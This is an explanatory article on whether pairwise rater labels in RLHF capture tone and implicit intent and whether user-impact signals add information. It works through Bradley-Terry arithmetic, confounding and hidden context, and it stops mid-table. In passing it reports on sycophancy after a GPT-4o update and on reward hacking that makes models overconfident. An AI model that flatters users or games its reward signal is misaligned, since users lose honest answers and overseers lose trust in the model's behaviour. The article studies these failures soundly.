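# Does pairwise rater feedback capture tone and implicit intent, and do signals of user impact add anything?

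## Pairwise ratings, subtle cues and user-impact signals

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its replies. Developers turned to it because much of what people want from a reply, such as a clear explanation or the right tone in a condolence note, can't be checked by software the way a sum or a piece of code can. People can usually say which of two attempts they prefer, even when they could have written neither. In *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on how developers gather such judgements, Lambert gives this as a core reason why RLHF works.

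A rater, usually a paid worker, reads a prompt (the text someone sends to the model) and two replies to it, then picks the better reply. This choice is recorded as a pairwise label. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a second program, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The chat model, now called the policy, then answers new prompts. Developers score each answer with the reward model and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. They also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to what the raters saw.

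The step from choices to scores rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 raters in 100 would choose A. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. In training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.37 and training pushes the two scores a little further apart. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the scores the other way, more than twice as hard. Over many similar pairs, the gap settles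 where the predicted share of choices matches the observed share, and the raters' reasons for choosing are not part of the calculation.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model, and adjusts most where the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order.

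Pairwise labels are now one of several training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training a chat model first on examples of ideal responses, then through reinforcement learning with many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Tone can't be checked against a correct answer, so training it depends mostly on the signals based on someone's judgement.

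### One message, two replies

Suppose a chat assistant tells a user at six in the evening that a report relies on last year's figures. The user, the person who is in the conversation and lives with its effects, writes, "fine, I'll redo the whole report tonight". A plain reply might be, "Start with the two tables in section 3. They are the only part that uses the old figures, so the rest can stand." A warmer reply might give the same advice but begin with, "What a miserable thing to find out at this hour."

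The two replies give identical advice but differ in warmth and in whether they show any recognition that "fine" was not cheerful. These are subtle cues, qualities of a reply beyond its stated content. Others include hedging and a correct reading of implicit intent, which is what the user wants but has not said. Here the user's intent is unclear, so the warm reply is not necessarily better. The user may want some sympathy, or may want to get on with the tables and find condolences from a machine irritating.

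Users' messages can hide a clear reaction to an assistant's reply. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with assistants on tasks of their own choosing and privately note, as they went, why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. In one conversation, a nervous first-time international traveller asks for help preparing for a trip to a conference and gets a standard checklist. The traveller privately complains that it is generic and ignores the conference, but then asks only for a structured breakdown. Frontier models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversations. These are self-reports from paid participants who knew they had to produce them, so the dataset cannot show how much ordinary users think and leave out.

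Raters have only the text to judge from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early account of RLHF for general instructions, describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs for each. OpenAI's customers had written 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts behind the reward model's training data, so for about four in five prompts the contractors were judging replies to someone they didn't know. The researchers asked them to "infer the intent of the user who wrote the prompt" and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. In the written guidance for the final evaluations, the researchers credited a reply for "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", and told contractors to decide borderline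 cases by imagining which reply they themselves would rather get from an assistant trying to help.

So inferring implicit intent was part of the labelers' job from early on. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, because the labelers were not the users, a user's real intention could diverge from "what the labeler thought was intended from only reading the prompt". They add that the labelers could not see the context in which anyone would read a given reply. They do not measure this divergence, and their data would have been poorly suited to it. Only 8.4% of the customer prompts were chat, and a tired remark about a report would have been rare among requests to generate or rewrite text.

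Some developers have had raters write the prompts themselves. In the interface that Anthropic used for its early models, as Lambert describes it, the labeler holds the conversation and picks between two replies along the way. Such a rater knows what the message meant but, unlike a real user, has no work to redo if the reply is bad. People who judge replies to their own prompts may also reward flattery, an argument for separating the roles that Lambert traces to the AI researcher John Schulman. A separate rater misses some of the user's meaning but is perhaps less swayed by flattery.

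### Where a cue can drop out

Between the user's frustration and the behaviour of the finished model lie four stages, and the cue can disappear at any of them.

The rater may miss the cue and read "Fine, I'll redo the whole report tonight" as a statement of plans. The opening of the warm reply then looks like padding.

A rater who notices a subtle cue may still give a label that doesn't record it. For example, a rater might find the warm reply slightly better in tone but slightly worse in length, and call it a tie. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties before training. Other teams have let raters say how much better one reply is, on an eight-point scale in one early project, but Lambert notes that developers reduced even those answers to a choice between the two replies for the reward model.

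Even when the labels do contain the cue, the reward model may not learn it. If raters keep choosing the warm reply, and that reply is also longer and contains the word "miserable", the model may learn to reward length or that word instead of warmth. In *Lecture 8*, a talk from the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert points out that a single score has to represent tone, format, length, helpfulness, taste and more. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model judges any one of these. In an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not seen 69.6% of the time, close to the rate at which labelers agreed with one another. A reward model could reach that accuracy and still guess at random on every pair that differs only in warmth.

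Finally, the policy may not reflect what the reward model has learned. The penalty for drifting keeps it close to its earlier behaviour, and other reward signals push it in different directions. OpenAI described something similar after a failed update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The company believes that several changes, including a new reward signal, together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of honesty). If that diagnosis is right, the primary signal still contained the preference against flattery, but the model's behaviour no longer reflected it. DPO combines the last two stages, since the policy serves as its own reward model.

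All four failures give the user a flat reply, but they need different remedies and different evidence. Better instructions might help a rater who overlooks a user's frustration, but they wouldn't fix a reward model that scores length as if it were warmth. Labels only record what raters chose, so researchers have to examine the trained policy's replies to see what effect those choices had. Lambert describes this link between rater choices and policy behavior as largely unaudited.

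Pairwise ratings do sometimes capture subtle cues, and the trained model occasionally exaggerates them. InstructGPT tended to hedge, answering simple questions with a list of possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. They suspect that labelers therefore favoured replies that hedged and that the reward model picked this up, but they did not test it. If they are right, the ratings passed on a quality of tone, which the model then exaggerated.

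### Signals from the person in the conversation

A rater judges the text of a reply, whereas a user-impact signal is any measurement of how the reply affected the user. These measurements vary widely.

The most familiar signals of user impact are reactions, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji or a choice between two replies shown side by side, but they are scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give such feedback, and *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant. Developers still train on reactions. The new reward signal in the GPT-4o update consisted of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI concluded that it had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. The user with the report,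 for example, might well give a thumbs-up for the sympathetic opening regardless of how the rest of the evening goes.

Continued use covers whether the user carries on, comes back later or leaves. Hong and colleagues examined 2,000 complaints and report that more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint. But people also leave when they have what they came for. If the user goes silent after the plain reply, the most likely explanation may be that they have the tables in section 3 open on their screen. Long sessions are no more reliable as a signal, and Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a company may want to maximise time on its platform when its users do not.

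Follow-up messages are far more common than reactions. In the same 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 cases of a user repeating a request and 4,773 of a user rephrasing one, against 199 open complaints. Some of this feedback applies only to the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to judge whether critical follow-ups should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and found that only 47.9% should. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan has not shown that the recipe was bad. A user's wish for sympathy at a particular moment is arguably just as personal.

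Reading traces are signals that users leave unintentionally as they read. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse movements, and gaze through a webcam, while people read replies. Hong and colleagues used a cruder trace, timing, and flagged 756 cases in which the next message arrived too soon for the user to have read the reply properly. Reading traces can show that someone lingered over a warm opening sentence, but not whether it touched or annoyed them.

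Measured later outcomes come closest to what most people would mean by impact. Examples include whether the report was finished, how the user felt about it the next morning, and whether they could spot outdated figures unaided a month later. A chat log seldom contains this information, so a researcher has to ask the user later or set a test. When a study targets one such effect and measures it separately from the signals under examination, that effect is the study's outcome.

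### Two separate questions

One question is whether pairwise labels convey subtle cues and an understanding of implicit intent. The other is whether user-impact signals add information to raters' judgements, meaning that they improve the prediction of an outcome when the texts and labels are already known.

Knowing whether pairwise labels capture tone and implicit intent doesn't settle whether user signals add anything. Suppose all four stages work perfectly, so that raters notice the user's frustration and prefer the warm reply, the reward model learns exactly that preference, and the policy becomes warm. The policy has then learned the raters' view of how to treat a frustrated stranger. If this user wanted only the section number, that view was mistaken, and no number of further labels from the same raters would reveal the mistake. If raters instead miss the frustration, user signals may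 not help either, because thumbs and clicks may be too sparse or too ambiguous to make up for the loss. A user signal might also help only as a second rater's opinion would, by averaging out some noise.

Research on users' follow-up messages has not settled this question. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to improve models using the content of these messages, and found gains on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the evaluation method is at fault. They had two models revise unsatisfactory replies from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model addressed the complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it; the smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. For the cases where only the revision made with feedback succeeded, they asked a strong language model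 which of the two revisions was better. It chose the successful one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

This result is weaker evidence about raters than it looks, though it seems to show users knowing something that a reader of the two texts overlooks. The judge was a language model, and no paid human made the same comparisons. Success meant dealing with the feedback, which only one of the two revisions had been written to address. A language model also decided what counted as success, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed with human annotation at a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

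## What one comparison can carry in theory

A pairwise label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, which is very little for something as subtle as tone. If a rater picks the warm reply about the report, we can't tell from the label whether the reason was the warmth, the extra length or a misclick. But a reward model learns from many thousands of labels, and a preference too faint to detect in any one of them can be clear across all of them.

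Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated a rater who preferred some numbers between −10 and 10 to others, with a narrow peak of preference near −2.5 and a broad one near 2.5. The rater never described these preferences and only chose between two numbers at a time, but a reward model recovered both peaks from 32,768 such choices. The rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the pairs covered the whole range evenly, which can't be expected with real replies. Still, the simulation shows that limiting the rater to two-way choices does not in itself prevent a reward model from learning such preferences. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) that labels can even pass on a trait visible in neither text, though their biased judge was a language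 model, not a human.

### Shared features cancel

To see which cues the labels can teach, it helps to write a reply's score as a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy, length and warmth. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this form to the last layer of a reward model, which adds up features that the earlier layers have computed. The difference between two replies is then

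r(A) − r(B) = w₁(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + w₂(f₂(A) − f₂(B)) + …

where each f is a feature and each w is its weight. The Bradley-Terry formula uses nothing but this difference. A feature with the same value in both replies contributes its weight times zero, however large the weight.

Both replies about the report recommend starting with the two tables in section 3, so they differ only in that one opens with sympathy. If both openings were equally warm, a rater who cared about warmth above all else would produce the same labels as a rater who was indifferent to it.

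Shen and colleagues use Fisher information to measure how much a comparison reveals about an unknown weight. For a single feature, this is p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability that A wins and d is the difference in the feature, so the information is zero when d is zero. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes the extreme case, in which comparing an option with itself yields no information. A developer who draws both replies from a uniformly polite model will therefore learn nothing about how much raters value politeness, no matter how many labels the developer buys.

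Anything that belongs to the prompt alone also cancels, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025). This matters for implicit intent because the user's frustration is in the prompt. It is the same for both replies, so it can affect the label only by changing how much some feature of the replies is worth. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example is conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in a story. In the same way, warmth might be worth w to any user and an extra v to a frustrated one. The label depends on w + v in pairs with frustrated messages and on w in pairs with calm ones, so the reward model needs both kinds to learn v, and without them it may learn to favor warmth but not when warmth matters more.

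### How many pairs a faint cue needs

Suppose two replies differ only in warmth, which adds 0.1 to the warmer reply's score. Since sigmoid(0.1) is about 0.525, raters choose the warmer reply about 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, a difference too small to notice in a few dozen labels.

With p so close to one half, p(1 − p) is about 0.25, and each pair that differs in warmth supplies that much Fisher information. From n such pairs, the standard error of the estimated weight is 1/√(0.25n), or 2/√n. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives a rule of thumb for the rest: to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) So 0.1 must equal 2.8 × 2/√n, which gives

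n = (2.8 × 2 / 0.1)² = 56² = 3,136 pairs.

If warmth differs in only one pair in ten, the dataset needs about 31,000 pairs. Developers can afford that many, and InstructGPT's training data would probably have been enough. Detecting a cue half as strong takes four times as many pairs.

Learning when to be warm takes more pairs. If half the messages come from frustrated users, detecting an extra v of 0.1 takes 12,544 pairs that differ in warmth, because the estimate is a difference between two groups, each with half the data. If one message in ten comes from a frustrated user, it takes about 35,000 such pairs. If, in addition, only one pair in ten differs in warmth, the total is about 350,000 pairs.

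These figures are optimistic because they assume that someone has already identified warmth as the feature to look for and can measure it without error. A reward model has to detect it among everything else that varies. The figures also assume that raters are almost evenly split between the two replies. When one reply contains a blunder and 95 raters in 100 reject it, p(1 − p) falls to 0.0475, so the pair provides about a fifth as much information about warmth as a close one. Shen and colleagues compare this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner provides little information about either player's ability.

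A reward model will learn some of the cue from fewer pairs, since training doesn't require statistical significance, but it will also fit a good deal of noise. Even with 3,136 pairs, a 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.1 would run from about 0.03 to 0.17. The arithmetic gives no reason to think that binary labels can't capture subtle cues, but whether real datasets contain enough pairs that differ in tone is an empirical question.

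More labels do not cure every problem, however.

### Warmth that always comes with length

The sympathetic opening in the report example adds ten words. If every warm reply in a dataset is ten words longer than the reply it is compared with, and raters choose it 60% of the time, the labels show only that warmth and ten extra words are together worth about 0.4. A reward model could assign all of that to warmth. It could also assign 0.04 to each word and nothing to warmth, or 0.06 to each word and −0.2 to warmth, which penalises warmth. All three fit the labels equally well, and their predictions differ only on pairs that break this pattern, such as a short warm reply and a long cold one.

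Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that no analysis can separate perfectly correlated features, and that strongly correlated ones take a lot of data to separate. The warmth calculation would require about ten times as many pairs if the differences in warmth and in length had a correlation of 0.95. Topic and tone can also be correlated. Models tend to answer work-related prompts formally, so a dataset may contain few informal replies to messages like the one about the report, and little evidence of whether anyone would like them.

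Length is a common confounder in practice. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between a standard reward model's scores and reply length. Some of that correlation may reflect quality, since longer replies can be better. The paper's proposed remedy lowered the correlation only to 0.468.

Stronger corrections have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which balancing the lengths in the training data weakened the link between length and score, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer reply. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), some reward models trained on data curated against wordiness scored concise wrong answers above correct ones. A safer way to learn about warmth is to collect pairs in which it varies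 while length stays the same.

### Raters who want opposite things

If half the raters choose the warm reply 70% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, it wins 50% of its comparisons overall, and the reward model gives the two replies the same score. Raters choosing at random would produce the same result, and more labels would only confirm more precisely that the scores are equal. If the group that favors the warm reply made up 55% of raters, the reply would win 52% of the time, so an apparently faint preference can be two strong ones that nearly cancel. Records of who gave which label could separate the groups, but a standard reward model doesn't receive them.

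Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that, under hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another reply from the same set, so it does not measure how much anyone gains from the reply.

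They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, a gain of 1.2 units per user. But users prefer the answer without the grant in four out of five comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. It would also learn to leave out a sympathetic sentence that mildly irritates most people and greatly helps a few.

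No algorithm can fully repair this from comparisons alone, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even an unlimited supply doesn't always reveal which reply has the higher average benefit. They also prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, the learned ranking does match average benefit. Warmth probably doesn't meet that condition, because people disagree more about sympathy than about which tables to fix. Average benefit isn't always the better guide, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

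To detect hidden context in real labels, they trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each reply. They used a dataset in which some labels recorded which reply was more helpful and others recorded which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for models trained only on the helpfulness labels and 77% for those trained only on the harmlessness labels. With the two sets combined and the instructions hidden, the figure fell to 53%. The method can detect that context is missing, but someone still has to work out what that context is.

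### Intent that the rater can't see

Hidden context in this sense affects the label but isn't available to the reward model. By contrast, a user's private purpose may never affect an outside rater's label at all.

A hundred users might send the same message about redoing the report, with 70 wanting only the section number and 30 wanting some sympathy. The raters see 100 identical prompts. If they tend to read "fine" as weariness, they might choose the warm reply 60 times, regardless of which users wanted it. More labels would estimate the 60% more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to 30%.

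If the 100 users chose for themselves, the warm reply would win 30 times and the plain one 70, so the reward model would learn to favour the plain one. That is a better guess about what the typical sender wants, but 30 people would still get the reply they like less. The policy receives the same words from everyone, so it cannot tell these users apart without another clue, such as an earlier message or an answer to a question.

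Labels from the people who wrote the prompts can also mislead. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics and like replies full of jargon. If only experts ask such questions, a reward model can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the asker's expertise. A frightened patient who asks about a rare condition may then get a reply written for a specialist. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes this correlation, but raters then again have to guess what the user meant.

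### How much better, and how anyone would know

One rater may find the warm reply slightly nicer, while another finds the plain reply so cold that it would put them off the assistant, yet both give the same label. In principle, the Bradley-Terry formula infers strength from consistency, so a reply chosen 60% of the time gets a score lead of 0.4 and one chosen 90% of the time gets a lead of 2.2. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) points out that this is difficult when each comparison is rated only once, as is typical in large-scale training. The reward model then has to estimate the lead from other, similar pairs. Consistency is also an imperfect measure of strength, since nearly everyone might prefer a reply without a typo even if hardly anyone cares about the difference.

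Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer one reply to another. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated each reply separately on a five-point scale, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not choose "equally good". When both replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs. So comparisons pick up differences that a five-point scale misses, although those differences may not include tone.

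The researchers then trained reward models on the same prompts and replies but with different types of label. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Direction of the preference only | 91.5 |
| Direction, with strength as a required gap between scores | 91.5 |
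| Direction, with strength as the weight of the pair | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings of single replies | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

With weighting, a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Preference strength added 1.2 points when training used it as a weight, but nothing when training used it as a required gap. Combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone, and a further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1. But RewardBench has no category for tone. The gain from weighting came mainly from safety and difficult chat comparisons, while the reasoning score fell.

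The strength figures in this dataset also mix how strongly annotators preferred a reply with how much they agreed, because Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels for each pair. They left out the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as those where two annotators slightly preferred one reply and a third slightly preferred the other. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but it may also have removed many of the pairs that differed only in a subtle cue.

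Timing the raters would spare them the extra question. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) draws on psychological research showing that people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use a standard model of this, the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up noisily in the rater's mind until it reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up faster when the difference in reward, r, is larger. With the threshold set to 1, the rater chooses the better option with probability sigmoid(2r) and takes tanh(r)/r units of time on average.

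When r is 2, the better reply wins 98.2% of the time, and when r is 3 it wins 99.8% of the time. Choices barely distinguish the two cases, but the average time drops from 0.48 to 0.33. A faint cue affects choices more than it affects time. A reply that wins 52.5% of the time has an r of 0.05, and its average time is within 0.1% of the average for an exact tie. Timing the choice therefore adds almost nothing when two replies differ only in warmth.

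Response times could still help measure warmth in pairs where most raters agree. Under Sawarni and colleagues' formulas, a pair on which 95 of 100 raters agree provides about a fifth as much information as an evenly split pair if only the choice is known, and about three fifths as much if the response time is known too. They tested their method on simulated data and images. Response times are harder to interpret for text because they include reading time, which increases with the length of a reply whether or not the rater likes it.

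Kaufmann and colleagues tested several measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons with four annotations per pair. Their method ranks comparisons by apparent strength and trains the reward model to match that order. Where annotators might differ in speed or habit, it ranks each annotator's comparisons separately. Response time performed poorly. They suspect this was because annotators also had to record reasons and other judgements, which made the timings noisier. Using the annotators' own statements of strength raised the score on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, but this requires several people to judge every pair.

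## What preference datasets reveal about tone

A reward model can learn about tone from a preference dataset only if the paired replies differ in tone and people choose one tone more often than the other. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature a measurable preference if it differs between the two replies often enough for labels to reveal a preference about it, and an expressed preference if it predicts which reply people chose.

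Suppose a dataset contains hundreds of messages from tired office workers, and every reply opens with a line of sympathy. Raters' preference for warmth cannot be measured because both replies in each comparison are warm. If the developer replaces some of them with brisk replies, it can be measured. The data show a preference only if the sympathetic replies then win clearly more or less often than the brisk ones.

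### From pairs of replies to named features

Researchers who want to know what people reward usually choose some qualities in advance, such as politeness or humour, and count how often people prefer the reply with more of each, so they can miss qualities they did not think to list. Movva and colleagues used a program to find differences between replies first, and named them afterwards. They studied seven public datasets, leaving out questions with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

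They first turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that encodes its meaning, and subtracted one reply's numbers from the other's. To make the resulting differences readable, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a handful of features. It had 32 features for each dataset, with an average of four active per pair. A feature's value is positive if reply A has more of the quality and negative if reply B does.

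To name each feature, Movva and colleagues gave GPT-5 five pairs with high values on that feature and asked what distinguished the replies. They then had a smaller language model choose which reply in each of 300 other pairs better fitted the description. They kept a name only if these choices correlated significantly with the feature's values, and about 20 of the 32 names met this test in a typical dataset. The correlation averaged only 0.33, so a name such as "neutral, formal tone" is a rough label for what the feature measures.

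The last step links features to choices, one feature at a time:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the replies, and α, β and γ are fitted to the labels. Including ℓ accounts for any preference for longer replies, so β reflects only what the feature adds at a given length.

Movva and colleagues report each effect as the difference in win rate between replies that have more of a feature than their rival and replies that have less, at the same length. A difference of 9 percentage points means the reply with more of the feature wins about 54.5% of the time and its rival 45.5%.

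To check that the features capture something real, the researchers used all 32 together to predict people's choices. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives reply A a higher probability in a pair that A won than in a pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that the researchers trained on the same labels and that could use anything in the text. The 32 features, most of which can be named, therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

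One of the datasets, Community Alignment, also includes some raters' explanations of their choices. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four features active for the same pair of replies. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features drawn at random. The 33.3% reflects how easily a vague explanation can match a vague feature, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The result is weak evidence about tone, because the replies in Community Alignment are fairly uniform in style.

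### The same tone can win in one dataset and lose in another

The datasets come from different settings. Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website who compare two models' replies. PRISM's demographically diverse participants talked to models about contested subjects such as abortion and religion. HH-RLHF is an early Anthropic dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The Reddit labels are upvotes on comments that people wrote, so no paid raters were involved. Several of the features Movva and colleagues found concern tone, at least in part.

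| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| HH-RLHF | Keeps a neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses affirmation or good wishes | 0 | 11% |
| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
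| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 | 10% |

So labels do record preferences about tone, but most of these preferences are faint. In PRISM, formal replies have a win rate of 54.5%, which corresponds to a score lead of about 0.18. By the earlier calculation for a faint cue, detecting this lead takes just under 1,000 pairs that differ in formality, or roughly 10,000 pairs in total if only one in ten differs.

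Whether raters care about a feature of tone varies less across datasets than whether they like or dislike it. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose a dozen general features and had a language model judge 10,000 pairs per dataset on each. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and Arena data, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM raters' dislike of informality was the largest effect of all.

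The people, prompts and replies all differ between the datasets, so this does not show that a Reddit reader and a PRISM participant would disagree about the same reply. A joke that suits a thread about burnt toast may be out of place in a conversation about abortion. But if a developer trains a reward model on the pooled datasets, the opposite preferences will partly cancel, as they do when raters disagree, unless the model can distinguish the kinds of conversation from their prompts.

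Hedging looks like the clearest case, since replies that hedge lose heavily in both HH-RLHF and Arena. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the opposite of their own labelers, whom they had told to reward epistemic humility. The HH-RLHF feature, however, covers both replies that admit a doubt before answering and replies that never answer. People may have rejected the replies that never answer because they lacked content, just as they favoured direct advice over clarifying questions by 7 points. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise any expression of doubt, and Movva and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. This would be reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a feature that correlates with reward without improving what the score is meant to measure.

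PRISM's participants seem to have preferred some hedging, but not too much. Replies that asserted definite opinions lost 8 points, and replies that declined to express any view on a controversial topic lost 14. A single weight on "hedging" cannot represent this preference.

All these figures are correlations, so they don't establish why annotators preferred one reply to another. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found replies that answered a request for formal outfits by recommending thrift shops, and a request for help with a first website by discussing renewable-powered hosting. Annotators apparently rejected these replies because they were irrelevant. The 5-point loss for replies about emotions and well-being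 may have the same cause, in which case we can learn little from it about how people would judge sympathy offered to someone who needed it.

A correlation in the labels can still change what a reward model learns. Arena's visitors voted against refusals so consistently that a reward model trained on their votes picked the safe reply on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature, the figure rose to 46.2%. They did not try this with a tone feature, and most tone effects are much weaker than the 31-point penalty for refusing.

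Community Alignment records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's weight varied between annotators. This let them check whether a weak average preference hid opposing ones. Annotators differed most over prose versus bulleted lists. The average annotator disliked prose, but an estimated 18% preferred it. They differed least, or close to it, on personal emotions, empathy and psychological well-being. The weak average preference there does not seem to come from opposing preferences cancelling out, at least for the travel plans, career questions and similar requests that fill the dataset.

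### Tone has to vary first

Participants in both PRISM and Community Alignment were told to start a conversation guided by their values, but Movva and colleagues found very different features in the two datasets. In PRISM, replies differ in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, they differ in subject and values, such as luxury versus budget travel or practical steps versus a change of mindset, while the style stays much the same.

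The likely reason is how each project obtained its replies. PRISM drew them independently from 21 language models at high temperature, a setting that makes a model's wording more varied. Different developers had trained these models, some to be chatty and some to be stiff, so tone varied without anyone planning it. Community Alignment told a single model to write four replies with diverse values, and the model wrote all four in the same voice.

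A developer who trained a reward model on Community Alignment alone would therefore learn a good deal about what people want from a travel recommendation, but much less about how they want it phrased. Learning about phrasing would require new replies, such as warm, neutral and curt versions of the same advice.

The preferences a dataset can measure depend only on its replies, so the first two steps of the method need no labels. A developer can therefore check whether tone varies within its pairs of replies before paying anyone to compare them.

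### How often the friendlier reply wins

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start from a fixed list of 40 traits, which includes friendliness, politeness and empathy. For each trait, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a pair of replies and picks the one that shows more of it, or declares a tie. The researchers then compare Gemini's picks with people's choices:

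strength = relevance × κ

Relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one reply over the other, and it roughly indicates how measurable a preference about the trait is. The second term is Cohen's kappa (κ), which here equals 2 × the agreement rate − 1, so κ is 0 if people choose the friendlier reply half the time. The strengths for several tone traits, with length for comparison, are as follows.

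| The reply that … | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a friendlier tone | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
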